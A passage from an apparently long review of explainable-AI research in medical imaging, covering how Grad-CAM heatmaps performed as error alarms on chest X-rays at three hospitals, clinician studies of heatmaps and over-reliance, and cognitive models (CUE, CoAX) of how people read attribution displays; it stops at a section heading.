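They trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) on chest X-rays from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The test images were 21,834 X-rays from the same hospital, 720 from Stanford Hospital and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network checked each X-ray for up to 12 findings, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart, and made 303,768 decisions in total. Between 47 and 66 per cent of the positive decisions, or flags, were wrong, depending on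 the network and the site.

The heatmaps were poor at locating findings. For 520 findings at Stanford, radiologists had outlined the abnormal area, and other radiologists had marked its most typical point. The radiologists' point fell inside the outline in 88.8% of cases. The brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside it in 57.5% of cases for the DenseNet and 38.1% for the transformer.

A map could miss the exact spot and still be useful as an alarm, for example by drifting off the chest when the network is wrong. Chapagai and colleagues measured this with anatomical enrichment:

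E = (share of the attribution inside the chest region) / (share of the image that the chest region covers)

If the chest region covers 60 per cent of the image and contains 90 per cent of the attribution, then E = 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. Attribution spread evenly over the image gives 1, and a map with 30 per cent of its attribution on the chest gives 0.5. Dividing by the chest's share of the image helps adjust for differences in how hospitals frame the chest, but the highest possible score still depends on the framing. A map with all its attribution on the chest scores 1/0.6 = 1.67 here, but only 1.25 if the chest fills 80 per cent of the image.

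### Three hypotheses

The first of three hypotheses that Chapagai and colleagues wrote down before the analysis was that maps for the same finding would be less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital. This held for the DenseNet with five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi, and its maps did not become more concentrated for any finding. The transformer's maps shifted in both directions. Given how the score works, some of these shifts could come from how the images were framed. Regardless of the cause, a hospital could not use the shifts to judge whether the classifier had become less reliable.

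The second hypothesis was that correct flags would have higher enrichment than wrong ones. The researchers tested this with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen correct flag scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5. For comparison, they also calculated the AUC for the network's confidence, meaning how far its output lay above the threshold for a flag.

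The third was that enrichment would improve an error detector based on confidence. This detector combined how far the network's output was from the threshold with whether the output stayed similar when the X-ray was mirrored. The researchers fitted it on NIH patients, with and without enrichment, and applied both versions to other NIH patients and to patients from the new hospitals.

| Network and site | AUC of confidence alone | AUC of enrichment alone | Change from adding enrichment to the detector |
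|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| DenseNet, Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| DenseNet, Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |
| Transformer, NIH | 0.660 | 0.524 | +0.000 |
| Transformer, Stanford | 0.656 | 0.536 | +0.005 |
| Transformer, Hanoi | 0.681 | 0.522 | +0.002 |

Enrichment performed close to chance everywhere except for the DenseNet in Hanoi. Adding it to the detector never helped noticeably, and the confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011 for either network at any site. Confidence was a modest but useful detector. In Hanoi, 56.6 per cent of the DenseNet's flags were wrong. Keeping only the more confident half lowered this to 42.1 per cent, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment lowered it to 50.3 per cent. At NIH, selecting by enrichment was slightly worse than keeping every flag.

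Enrichment was informative for the DenseNet in Hanoi but made the detector worse, because its relation to errors had reversed. At NIH, among flags with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, so the detector learned to give enrichment a negative weight. In Hanoi, flags with more concentrated maps were more often right. LIME and SHAP maps shifted in the same direction between the two sites, so Grad-CAM did not cause the reversal. When the researchers refitted the detector on Hanoi data, enrichment received a positive weight but still brought no clear gain.

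Much of the reversal probably comes from the mix of findings. Within single findings, the typical AUC of the DenseNet's enrichment was 0.51 at NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi, so enrichment carried almost no information at either site. The published counts suggest how a pattern can still appear when findings are pooled. In Hanoi, the DenseNet flagged 195 cases of infiltration, a hazy density in the lung, but only 58 X-rays showed it. At least 137 of those flags were wrong, and their maps were less concentrated than average. Pooling them with other findings makes low enrichment look like a sign of error. Another hospital will have a different mix of findings, and nobody knows its mix of errors in advance.

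### Why the map repeats the score

For the DenseNet, there is also a mathematical reason not to treat a heatmap as a second opinion. The network's last convolutional layer produces 1,024 feature maps Aₖ, each a grid of H by W cells (here 10 by 10). Global average pooling replaces each grid with its mean:

aₖ = (1/HW) · Σ Aₖ(u,v)

A linear layer then multiplies the means by the weights for a class and adds a constant b, which gives the class score:

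z = Σₖ wₖaₖ + b

The class activation map uses the same weights on the same grids, but leaves out the averaging:

M(u,v) = Σₖ wₖAₖ(u,v)

Now take the average of this map over all its cells. The order of the two sums doesn't matter, so

(1/HW) · Σ M(u,v) = Σₖ wₖ · (1/HW) · Σ Aₖ(u,v) = Σₖ wₖaₖ = z − b

The map's average equals the class score, apart from the constant b. In such a network, the gradient of z with respect to every cell of grid k is wₖ/HW, so Grad-CAM produces the class activation map divided by HW, with negative values set to zero.

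Two X-rays might have maps with only four cells each, with b = 0. One map has the values 8, 0, 0 and 0, and the other has 2 in every cell. Both maps average 2, so both X-rays get a score of 2. A strong map and a high score are therefore the same evidence, and a doctor who feels reassured because they agree is counting it twice.

The map adds only the arrangement of its values. Among flags, enrichment was nearly uncorrelated with confidence, so it could have added information, but it had little to do with whether the flag was right. A confident false positive arises when something in the chest resembles the finding, and the map then marks the chest just as it does for a true positive. The derivation doesn't cover the transformer, which has no such pooling layer, but enrichment did no better there, even with LIME and SHAP.

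### A study without readers

Chapagai and colleagues tested a number computed from each heatmap, and nobody read the maps themselves. They can therefore rule out one kind of automatic alarm, but they have only indirect evidence about whether heatmaps would help radiologists. The number, enrichment, is also a crude summary. Fewer than 3 per cent of the DenseNet's flags scored below 1, so its maps were nearly always on the chest, and the score can't distinguish a map centred on a tumour from one centred on healthy lung beside it. A radiologist could, but only by recognising the healthy lung as healthy, which would be reason enough to reject the flag without a heatmap.

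The results undermine the habit of believing a finding because its heatmap lies on the right part of the body, since wrong flags usually had maps like that too. Only trials with doctors can measure how many radiologists have this habit and how many errors it leads them to accept.

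## Heatmaps shown to clinicians

Doctors ought to find heatmaps more useful than lay people do, because they know the anatomy being highlighted. Mistakes also do more harm in a hospital, so it matters whether a heatmap makes doctors more likely to accept a wrong finding.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies of how clinicians evaluate explanations of AI for medical images. Thirty-seven of the studies used attribution methods, most often Grad-CAM. About two thirds had ten participants or fewer. The reviewers rated only eight as having a low risk of bias, which required at least 20 participants.

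### Ratings of understanding and trust

The table shows how Ud Din and colleagues classified the results, counting only studies that explicitly measured an outcome. It covers all types of explanation.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
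| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety when the AI is wrong | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Clinicians rate heatmaps well on subjective measures. In one of the low-risk studies, 97 clinicians from several specialties gave Grad-CAM maps of chest X-rays high ratings for understandability and trust. In another, 31 clinical geneticists were satisfied with the saliency maps of a tool that looks for genetic syndromes in photographs of faces. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026), ten nuclear medicine radiologists used a simulated AI to help assess how far lung cancers had spread. All three kinds of explanation they saw, including attributions, made them more willing to adopt the AI.

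An older review, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024), found less uniform results across ten studies, some of which used data other than images. Explanations increased trust in five studies and had no significant effect in three. In the other two, the result depended on the explanation.

These ratings matter because doctors won't use a tool they dislike, but the ratings are weak evidence of understanding. In another low-risk study in the 2026 review, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood six types of AI output.

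Ratings of trust may also reflect how plausible a map looks. In *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024) showed X-rays of arms, hands and shoulders to 12 radiographers with extra training in writing diagnoses. They saw each examination first without help, then with Grad-CAM maps, and then with the AI's diagnosis. They trusted the AI more when the map marked the places they had picked themselves. Trust correlated more strongly with agreement with the map (0.52 and 0.58 on two measures) than with agreement with the diagnosis (0.31 and 0.37). For abnormal examinations, participants disagreed with the map 45.8 per cent of the time, and only two said the AI's feedback would change their mind. If doctors trust a map because they agree with it, they will trust it least when it marks something they have missed, which is when it could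 help most.

Surgeons in a recent survey were less satisfied with a heatmap than with any other addition to an AI's output. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026) asked 47 neurosurgeons about an AI that outlines anatomical structures during pituitary surgery. The surgeons saw one video frame with five different additions and rated their satisfaction with each. The saliency map averaged 3.62, just below similar training images at 3.68. A map of the AI's certainty averaged 4.18, and a percentage for its certainty averaged 4.08. When the surgeons ranked the options, the saliency map did not differ significantly from the AI's outline with no explanation (p = 0.071).

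The displays were mock-ups and the surgeons had no task to perform, so the survey measures only what they think they want. The chest X-ray study at three hospital sites gives some support to their preference for certainty, because the network's confidence was a better guide to errors than the position of its heatmap.

### Thirty-five neurosurgeons

The most informative experiment on heatmaps in the review is *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, by Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024). Weina Jin also led the work on EUCA. In the experiment, 35 neurosurgeons in Canada, 21 of them residents, had to decide from a brain MRI whether a glioma, a type of brain tumour, was a glioblastoma (grade IV) or a grade II or III tumour. Pathologists had confirmed each patient's tumour grade.

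The AI was a convolutional network that graded 22 of the study's 25 scans correctly. The researchers tested 16 attribution methods for faithfulness and chose SmoothGrad, which did best. For every scan, the surgeons went through three steps:

1. They graded the tumour on their own.
2. They saw the AI's prediction and decided again.
3. They saw the heatmap and made a final decision.

| | Alone | With prediction | With prediction and heatmap |
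|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 576 of 670 | 612 of 670 | 616 of 670 |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 50 of 89 | 42 of 89 | 43 of 89 |

The last two rows follow from the published counts of decisions. The prediction raised average accuracy by 5.2 points (p = 0.002). The heatmap added 0.8 points (p = 0.35), or about one more correct scan for every five surgeons.

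After seeing the AI's prediction, surgeons changed 44 decisions, always to match it. Thirty-six changes were right and eight were wrong, so the surgeons did better overall but worse on the scans that the AI had misjudged. An explanation should mainly help surgeons correct such errors. When the heatmap appeared, the surgeons and the AI shared 47 wrong answers. The surgeons then corrected three of them, but in two other cases they gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one.

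Comments from the surgeons help to explain this. Some used the map to find features they might have missed, or to check the AI when they disagreed with it. But they could not work out from the map what the AI had detected in the marked areas. One surgeon wondered whether a highlighted area meant dead tissue in the centre of the tumour, but there was more dead tissue elsewhere that the map had not marked. Another wanted to know why areas outside the tumour were highlighted. The Merlin users had similarly complained that they were shown where the AI had found something but not what it was, and the problem evidently remains even for people who know the anatomy.

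An MRI examination contains several types of image, and doctors prioritise certain types for a given task. In the team's earlier study, *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022), six neurosurgeons said they wanted to know how much each type had influenced the AI's output. They also expected the map to mark the features inside the tumour that distinguish one grade from another.

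A heatmap that matched a surgeon's own judgement did not guarantee a correct prediction. On average, surgeons rated the match at 6.1 out of 10. In the examples that Jin and colleagues published, one map for a correct prediction scored 3.1 and one for a wrong prediction scored 6.7, although the researchers have doubts about the second tumour's official grade.

The survey offered surgeons a heatmap for each scan, and 23 of the 35 accepted it for fewer than 30 per cent of scans. Surgeons were more likely to accept when they disagreed with the AI. The heatmaps didn't noticeably increase trust. Trust in the AI rose from 5.3 to 6.7 out of 10 when surgeons saw its test results, and was 6.6 after they had used the AI and its heatmaps.

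The order of the steps may have hidden part of the heatmap's effect. Surgeons had already committed to a decision twice before they saw the heatmap, and people are often reluctant to revise a decision. The surgeons also knew nothing about the patients beyond the scans, and no radiologists took part.

### What a before-and-after comparison measures

Without its second step, the glioma study would have looked like a success for heatmaps. Surgeons were right 82.5 per cent of the time at the start and 88.5 per cent at the end. But this gain has two parts:

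total gain = gain from the prediction + further gain from the heatmap

6.0 = 5.2 + 0.8

An experiment that measures doctors' accuracy only at the start and the end can't separate the effect of the heatmap from that of the rest of the AI output. To isolate the heatmap's effect, researchers need a condition in which doctors see the same output without the heatmap.

Several studies lack such a condition. In *A domain knowledge-based interpretable deep learning system*, nine radiologists first read breast ultrasound images alone, then received matching prototypes, contribution scores and the AI's estimate of cancer risk all at once. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* (2026), six intensive-care doctors looked for collapsed lungs on X-rays, recorded a diagnosis, and immediately looked again with the software's heatmaps. Any improvement could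 come from the second look, from learning what the software had detected, or from the heatmap as an explanation.

Some of the accuracy gains in the literature come from small studies. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* (2023), four radiologists classified 200 images of suspicious breast lesions as benign or malignant. They read the images twice without help, six weeks apart, which shows how much their answers varied between unaided readings. Ud Din and colleagues still class the study as a before-and-after design with a high risk of bias.

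The same problem affects the review's tally. For diagnostic decisions, the reviewers accepted either a baseline without explanations or one without any AI, so some of the 23 positive results may be effects of the AI's predictions. The glioma study is counted as positive because of the rise from 82.5 to 88.5 per cent, although the reviewers acknowledge elsewhere that the heatmap brought no significant gain. Reclassifying it as "no effect" would leave 22 positive results and five null ones. That is a small change, but the same doubt applies to every other study without an AI-only condition. The tally also gives equal weight to a study with four radiologists and one with 35 surgeons.

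Rosenbacke and colleagues describe an experiment in which 223 doctors read X-rays with and without annotations that marked the findings. The annotations made internists and emergency physicians more accurate (p = 0.042), but the benefit for radiologists was not significant (p = 0.12). Showing doctors where to look may therefore help those who don't specialize in reading X-rays. The original paper's title limits this benefit to correct advice. Annotations can also point to a finding more precisely than a typical attribution map does.

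The design of the map may matter too. In a 16-participant study included in the 2026 review, class activation maps from lower layers of the network, in traditional colours, led to higher accuracy than maps from higher layers. The study compared heatmaps with one another, so it can't show that using a heatmap is better than using none.

### A heatmap before the diagnosis

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the heatmap from that of the AI's diagnosis by showing the heatmap first, reversing the usual order. The participants, 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, looked for fractures and other abnormalities in X-rays of the arm and hand. They judged each image on its own and then with a Grad-CAM heatmap, before learning the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations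 because the researchers wanted to see how people respond to a system that does well in the laboratory but badly on hospital images.

| Participants' accuracy | No AI | After heatmap | After AI's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examinations | 52.2% | 52.8% | 60.6% |
| Abnormality present | 62.7% | 58.5% | 70.3% |
| No abnormality | 47.8% | 48.6% | 53.4% |
| AI right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| AI wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |

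The heatmap made almost no difference overall, but it seems to have done harm on examinations with an abnormality. For the statistical test, Rainey and colleagues report a larger fall than the table shows, from 65.85 to 57.62 per cent (p = 0.015), then a rise to 72.35 per cent after the diagnosis. These figures match the unweighted average of the student and radiographer groups. Most of the fall came from the students, who fell from 63.3 to 50.7 per cent, while qualified radiographers fell from 68.4 to 64.5 per cent.

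One possible reason is that a heatmap is hard to interpret without the prediction it explains. A bright patch on a wrist could mark the area the AI used as evidence for a fracture or the area it used to rule one out. Participants who didn't know which had to guess. Students changed their minds more often than radiographers, perhaps because they were more willing to guess.

The result needs confirmation. Only nine examinations showed an abnormality, each participant saw three examinations, and 40 of the 94 people took part on a mobile phone. The researchers scored the first two stages image by image and the last by whole examination. If a fracture was visible in only one of several images, a participant who correctly saw nothing in the others could have lost marks in the first two stages. The rise after the AI's diagnosis may therefore partly reflect the change in scoring, but that change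 doesn't affect the comparison before and after the heatmap.

On a scale from 0 to 5, trust in the AI fell from 4.1 to 3.4 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among radiographers, a sensible reaction to a system that was wrong nearly half the time. Lower trust did not fully protect participants from the AI's errors. Their accuracy on the examinations it misjudged still fell by 4.8 points between the first stage and the last.

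### When the advice is wrong

Only six of the 51 studies in the 2026 review explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from an AI's mistakes. The review omits the largest experiment on this question because people had designed its explanations by hand. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) gave 92 radiologists correct and incorrect suggestions about mammograms. Different groups received no explanation, a partial one or an extensive one. They also tried to influence the radiologists' attitude to the AI in advance. The radiologists made 2,760 decisions in total.

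Ud Din and colleagues report that neither heatmaps alone nor heatmaps with numerical attributes reduced over-reliance on the incorrect suggestions. Because the explanations were hand-made, the experiment can't show how well a particular attribution method works. But like the oracle maps drawn for the bus and train networks, it suggests that noisy or unfaithful maps are not the whole problem.

Heatmaps can protect doctors from bad AI advice only if they prompt doctors to examine that advice more closely. Nagendran and colleagues (2024) tracked physicians' eye movements and found that they paid no more attention to the explanations when the AI's recommendations were unsafe than when they were safe. The physicians had no reason to look more closely unless they already suspected a problem. The glioma study fits this account, because surgeons were more likely to ask for the heatmap when they disagreed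 with the AI. A surgeon who has made the same mistake as the AI is therefore less likely to check.

In a randomized study with written patient cases, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) found that explanations did not offset the effect of a systematically biased model on clinicians' diagnoses. Such a model is especially dangerous in a hospital because it repeats the same error for the same kind of patient.

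More detailed explanations can make clinicians less accurate. In one of the review's low-risk studies, 28 clinicians received AI advice on breast cancer, first with little explanation and then with increasing detail. Their diagnoses were more accurate with the simplest version than with the versions that added maps of the tumour's location. The extra detail also made the advice harder to understand, while trust stayed about the same. In a crossover study with 16 participants, adding coloured saliency maps to the AI's predictions did not improve orthopaedists' accuracy.

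Ud Din and colleagues conclude that attribution methods are largely ineffective against over-reliance and may increase it. The first claim is well supported, but the second rests partly on studies that don't isolate the effect of heatmaps. In one, ten clinicians followed 86 per cent of the AI's predictions, even though the cases included deliberate misclassifications, but they did so with every format of explanation, including decision-tree rules. In another, explanations made six clinicians more confident in both correct and incorrect predictions, but the explanations were prototypes and scores for medical attributes, not heatmaps.

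### In the emergency department

Experiments can exaggerate the effect of an explanation because participants know they are supposed to look at it. *Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia* (Carlile, Hurt and colleagues, 2020) describes an AI for chest X-rays that UC San Diego Health introduced into its emergency department during the first wave of the pandemic. The system laid a coloured map over each X-ray to show where pneumonia was likely. Forty-five physicians took part.

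Ud Din and colleagues report that the physicians did not change their diagnoses, although the model was accurate. But Albert Hsiao, one of the researchers, said in ACEP Now's *Artificial Intelligence Tool Could Help Triage COVID-19 Patients in the Emergency Department* that the doctors had found the algorithm useful in a quarter of their patients. Both accounts can be true if "useful" mostly meant reassuring. A doctor who already suspects pneumonia may welcome a second opinion that agrees, and the diagnosis then stays the same.

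The deployment is also weaker evidence about saliency maps than it appears. Ud Din and colleagues describe the maps as Grad-CAM heatmaps, but they leave the study out of their own list of papers that used Grad-CAM. The algorithm was trained on 22,000 annotations by radiologists, and the map's colours showed the predicted probability of pneumonia in each region, not what led to that prediction. If doctors ignored the map, they ignored the AI's answer, and the deployment doesn't show how they would have responded to an explanation.

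Diagnoses improved significantly in a second deployment, where an AI graded narrowed neck arteries on ultrasound at three medical centres and gave real-time explanations that included Grad-CAM. The two cases differ in specialty, task and type of map, so comparing them can't show whether the explanations were responsible for the better result.

### Counterfactuals, examples and concepts

Ud Din and colleagues conclude that explanations based on examples and concepts are more promising than heatmaps. A counterfactual explanation for a medical image is a second version of that image, altered just enough to change the model's output. Comparing the two shows what would have to be different for the output to change, which a heatmap does not show.

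The reviewers' strongest evidence comes from Mertes and colleagues (2022), who used a generative network to produce counterfactual images. They randomly assigned 118 people to see explanations from counterfactuals, LIME or layer-wise relevance propagation. Counterfactuals did significantly better than both attribution methods on understanding, trust and satisfaction. The study is one of the best-designed in the review, with a sample size planned in advance and a separate group for each type of explanation.

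But the 118 participants were not medical experts. The review counts them among its 861 clinicians, so the true number is at most 743. The study also fails the review's requirement that healthcare professionals evaluate the explanations. Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) were stricter in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, excluding 18 papers because the participants lacked relevant knowledge for the task. Lay people may need to see a whole altered image to understand what a disease looks like, which a radiologist already knows. The result shows that counterfactuals can work better than heatmaps for patients or other lay viewers, but not whether they do for doctors.

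The evidence from clinicians comes from smaller studies. When Cabitza and colleagues (2024) showed 16 readers similar cases, accuracy rose from 78.8 to 80.9 per cent, and specialists benefited most. The following year, Cabitza and colleagues gave ten clinicians arguments for and against a diagnosis, which improved accuracy and helped them judge when to trust the AI. These are the only two positive results in the review's row for safety. Both designs make doctors compare alternatives before deciding, which may explain why they worked, but neither study is large enough to establish this. The neurosurgeons surveyed by Khan and colleagues did not particularly favour examples, although those examples only illustrated how familiar the scene was to the AI.

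Concept explanations describe a prediction in terms doctors already use, such as anatomical landmarks. In the largest study of them, 46 clinicians at six hospitals assessed explanations of fetal ultrasound scans and rated them useful in about three quarters of cases. Clinicians rate heatmaps in much the same way.

Studies of prostate MRI come closest to a direct comparison of attribution maps and concept explanations within one specialty. Ten radiologists rated attribution maps poorly, mainly because the maps marked the wrong places, and a companion study found that such maps did not help radiologists detect lesions. In another study, seven readers using interactive concept explanations reported better understanding and more trust, and they scored lesions more accurately. However, the studies differed in design and participants, and the review lists both Grad-CAM and concepts as methods used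 in the seven-reader study.

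## How people read an attribution: the CUE and CoAX models

The neurosurgeons who graded brain tumours could see which area a heatmap highlighted but not what the network had found there. Other readers have trouble earlier, such as the participants in *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging* who reported difficulty with the colours because of colour blindness. An accuracy score doesn't distinguish between these problems, so several research groups have modelled how people read explanations, either as a series of stages or as a calculation that predicts a person's answer.

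### Three stages of understanding

The Cognitive Understanding of Explanations (CUE) model divides understanding into three stages and matches each with a property of the explanation that supports it (Labarta, Hoang et al., *See What I Mean?*, 2025).

| Stage in the reader | Property of the explanation | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Perception: making out the parts | Legibility | Pale yellow patches on white |
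| Comprehension: taking in what they show | Readability | A decision tree with over 20 nested branches |
| Interpretation: working out why the model gave its output | Interpretability | "Model output reflects input patterns" |

Suppose a network labels a photograph "tench", a kind of fish. The reader notices a red patch in the middle of the heatmap and knows from experience with heatmaps what red means. They then need some knowledge of the network and its data to draw a conclusion. The reader's goals also affect which parts of the display they attend to.

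Labarta and colleagues tested CUE by varying the colours of heatmaps. They recruited 455 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, including 78 who reported a visual impairment, which was colour blindness in 55 cases. Each participant judged 16 images with heatmaps from LRP, Grad-CAM or LIME. The heatmaps came in three palettes: blue-white-red, Coolwarm (a softer blue to red) and Cividis, which was designed for people with colour-vision deficiency. For each image, participants said whether the AI's prediction was right, then rated their confidence, their effort and how efficiently they had worked.

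Accuracy was 51.4 per cent and did not differ significantly between people with and without an impairment for any palette. Participants could barely tell right from wrong predictions, accepting 69.6 per cent of the former and 66.8 per cent of the latter, yet their average confidence was 73 per cent. This resembles the HIVE results.

People with an impairment did report less confidence, more effort and lower efficiency. The table gives the size of each gap as a rank-biserial correlation. A value of 0.30 means that in a random pair with one person from each group, the person without an impairment gives the better rating about 65 per cent of the time.

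| Palette | Confidence | Effort | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue-white-red | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Cividis | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Coolwarm | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.69 |

Cividis should have narrowed the gap, but the gap was wider than with blue-white-red. This evidence is too weak to justify abandoning Cividis. Labarta and colleagues tested whether the two groups differed within each palette, but didn't test whether the gap changed between palettes. The p-values for Cividis and Coolwarm are also too large for groups of 377 and 78 people, and would fit groups about a quarter that size. With groups that small, the difference between Cividis and blue-white-red could be chance.

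Labarta and colleagues consider CUE validated because poor legibility was associated with more effort and less confidence. But they had decided in advance that effort measures perception and confidence measures comprehension, and their data can't be used to test that choice. The study also couldn't show whether poor legibility harms interpretation, since accuracy was already close to guessing. For now, CUE is more useful as a checklist for finding where a reader gets stuck than as a theory that predicts results.

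CUE also assumes that readers look at a static picture and move through the stages in order. In the bird study *Interactivity x Explainability*, six of the 24 participants went backwards, editing the bird and watching the explanation change to work out what the static version meant. The hover labels made it easier to connect pixels with parts of the bird, but participants did not rate their understanding of the model significantly higher with any interactive version.

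### How the drawing changes the judgement

How a designer draws attribution scores can change how well they seem to fit an object. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, showed 90 people Grad-CAM maps as heatmaps, contour lines or binary masks, which display only the regions above a threshold. Each person saw one of these formats in 60 trials. In each trial, the participant saw nine versions of one map with different settings, such as a higher or lower threshold, and selected every version that captured the object well.

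Zhao and colleagues chose maps that fitted the object imperfectly, because people can judge a perfect fit without help. They measured fit by overlap, the area shared by the map and the object divided by the total area they cover together. When overlap rose by 0.1, people accepted about 0.8 more of the nine heatmaps or contour drawings, but only 0.4 more of the masks. This is probably because faint colours let viewers dismiss a region as unimportant, whereas a mask shows every region as equally important.

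People were also more tolerant of maps that were too large than of maps that were too small. They accepted 3.6 of nine versions when the map extended beyond the object and 2.4 when it covered only part of it. The difference was greatest for heatmaps and contours. This tolerance favours coarse methods such as Grad-CAM, whose blobs often cover more than the object.

Zhao and colleagues used these answers to build a statistical model that predicts whether a viewer will accept a given setting. In a prototype for designers, they showed its predictions beside a slider. Designers could use the predictions to avoid misleading displays or to find the threshold at which a poor map looks convincing. The model predicts only whether a map seems to fit the object, so it addresses plausibility rather than faithfulness.

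Where an explanation appears also affects people's confidence in the AI. In *Designing for Confidence*, Karran, Demazure and colleagues (2022) showed 206 people an image, the AI's label and an explanation, then asked how confident they were that the AI would identify the next picture correctly. Confidence averaged 5.01 out of 7 when the explanation was overlaid on the image and 4.55 when it appeared on a black background beside it. Points, heatmaps and outlines did equally well when overlaid. On black, points did slightly better, perhaps because people could still recognise the object in them.

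Karran and colleagues measured people's confidence but not whether it was justified. The closest test of whether display affects performance is *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021), which displayed the same saliency maps either in rainbow colours or by blurring the unimportant parts of the photograph. People predicted the AI's behaviour about equally well with both. So far, display choices have had clearer effects on how people feel about an explanation than on how well they can use it.

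### Comparing the map with one's own

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose a calculation for how people interpret a heatmap. They assume that people first expect the AI to see what they see themselves. People then compare the heatmap with the one they would have drawn for each possible label, and move towards the label whose imagined map is more similar:

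P(label, given the map) ∝ P(label) · exp(−λ(1 − similarity))

P(label) is the expectation before seeing the map. The similarity is 1 when the two maps have the same pattern, and λ sets how quickly belief falls as they diverge.

To obtain these quantities, Yang and colleagues asked 41 people to predict, without heatmaps, which of two labels a network had given to each of 89 images. Another 137 people marked the regions they thought important for one label or the other. The researchers then compared the calculation with the answers of 46 people who did see heatmaps. Across images, predicted and actual accuracy correlated at 0.86.

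Part of this success comes from the starting point, which already includes other people's answers about the same images. But the calculation predicted the answers significantly better with the comparison of maps than with the starting point alone (p = 0.006). It also reproduced the main pattern in the results. Without heatmaps, people expected the network to be right 73 per cent of the time, though it had misclassified 59 of the 89 images. Heatmaps made people 14 points more accurate on the misclassified images and slightly less accurate on the ones the network had classified correctly.

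### Strategies for reading attribution scores

CoAX, short for Cognitive-Oriented Attribution eXplanation, models how people predict an AI's output from a table of attributes instead of a picture. *CoAX* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) tested two displays with datasets on wine quality, forest cover and adult income, each reduced to five attributes and two labels. The attribution display has a bar for each attribute, coloured by the label it favours. The importance display sets any score that doesn't support the AI's prediction to zero, much as Grad-CAM discards negative values.

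In the formative study, 20 undergraduates thought aloud while predicting the AI's output for two sets of ten cases. After each case they learned the AI's answer. Rawshan and colleagues identified four strategies:

- *Sensitive-features categorization*: people without an explanation settled on a few attributes that seemed to matter in general and ignored the rest.
- *Salient-features categorization*: people looked at the attributes with the longest importance bars in the current case and recalled earlier cases with similar values.
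- *Attribution sum*: people weighed the evidence for one label against the evidence for the other. Everyone with the attribution display did this. People with the importance display had to remember which label each attribute favoured.
- *Importance categorization*: people ignored the values and looked for patterns in the bars alone, for example that a longer bar for vinegar taint than for alcohol meant Type 1. This is a mistake, because the importance of an attribute depends on its value.

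Some participants found the importance bars confusing and went back to the first strategy.

The computation starts from a memory of past cases. The similarity between the current case and a remembered one is

S = exp(−αd + A), with A = −0.5 · ln(time since the remembered case)

where d is the distance between the two cases and α controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. Cases whose A drops below a threshold are forgotten. The probability of a label is its share of the total similarity.

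The three categorization strategies differ in what goes into d. For sensitive features, it is the few attributes that best separate the remembered cases of the two labels. For salient features, it is the attributes with the highest importance in the current case. Importance categorization puts the importance scores where the attribute values should be. Attribution sum works differently:

P(Type 2) = σ(ζ · Σ aᵣyᵣ), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

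Here aᵣ is the size of the score for attribute r, yᵣ is +1 if the reader thinks the attribute favours Type 2 and −1 if they think it favours Type 1, and ζ is how strongly the reader responds to the total. A fifth option, random guessing, covers people who weren't trying.

### One wine, three readings

Suppose the AI labels a wine Type 2. Alcohol contributes 0.5 towards that label and sulphates contribute 0.1, but vinegar taint contributes 0.3 towards Type 1. The average fitted value of ζ was 2.83.

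- With the attribution display, the total is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.3. The reader answers "Type 2" with probability σ(0.85) = 0.70.
- With the importance display, the bar for vinegar taint disappears. A reader who remembers that the other two attributes favour Type 2 gets 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, and the probability rises to σ(1.70) = 0.85.
- A reader of the importance display who wrongly remembers that alcohol favours Type 1 gets −0.5 + 0.1 = −0.4, and the probability falls to σ(−1.13) = 0.24.

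Hiding the contrary evidence makes the second reader more confident than the full evidence warrants, and a single false memory can mislead the third. The coloured bars avoid the memory error because readers don't have to remember a direction. All the bars in the importance display support the same label, but some participants still weighed them against each other.

### How well CoAX fits

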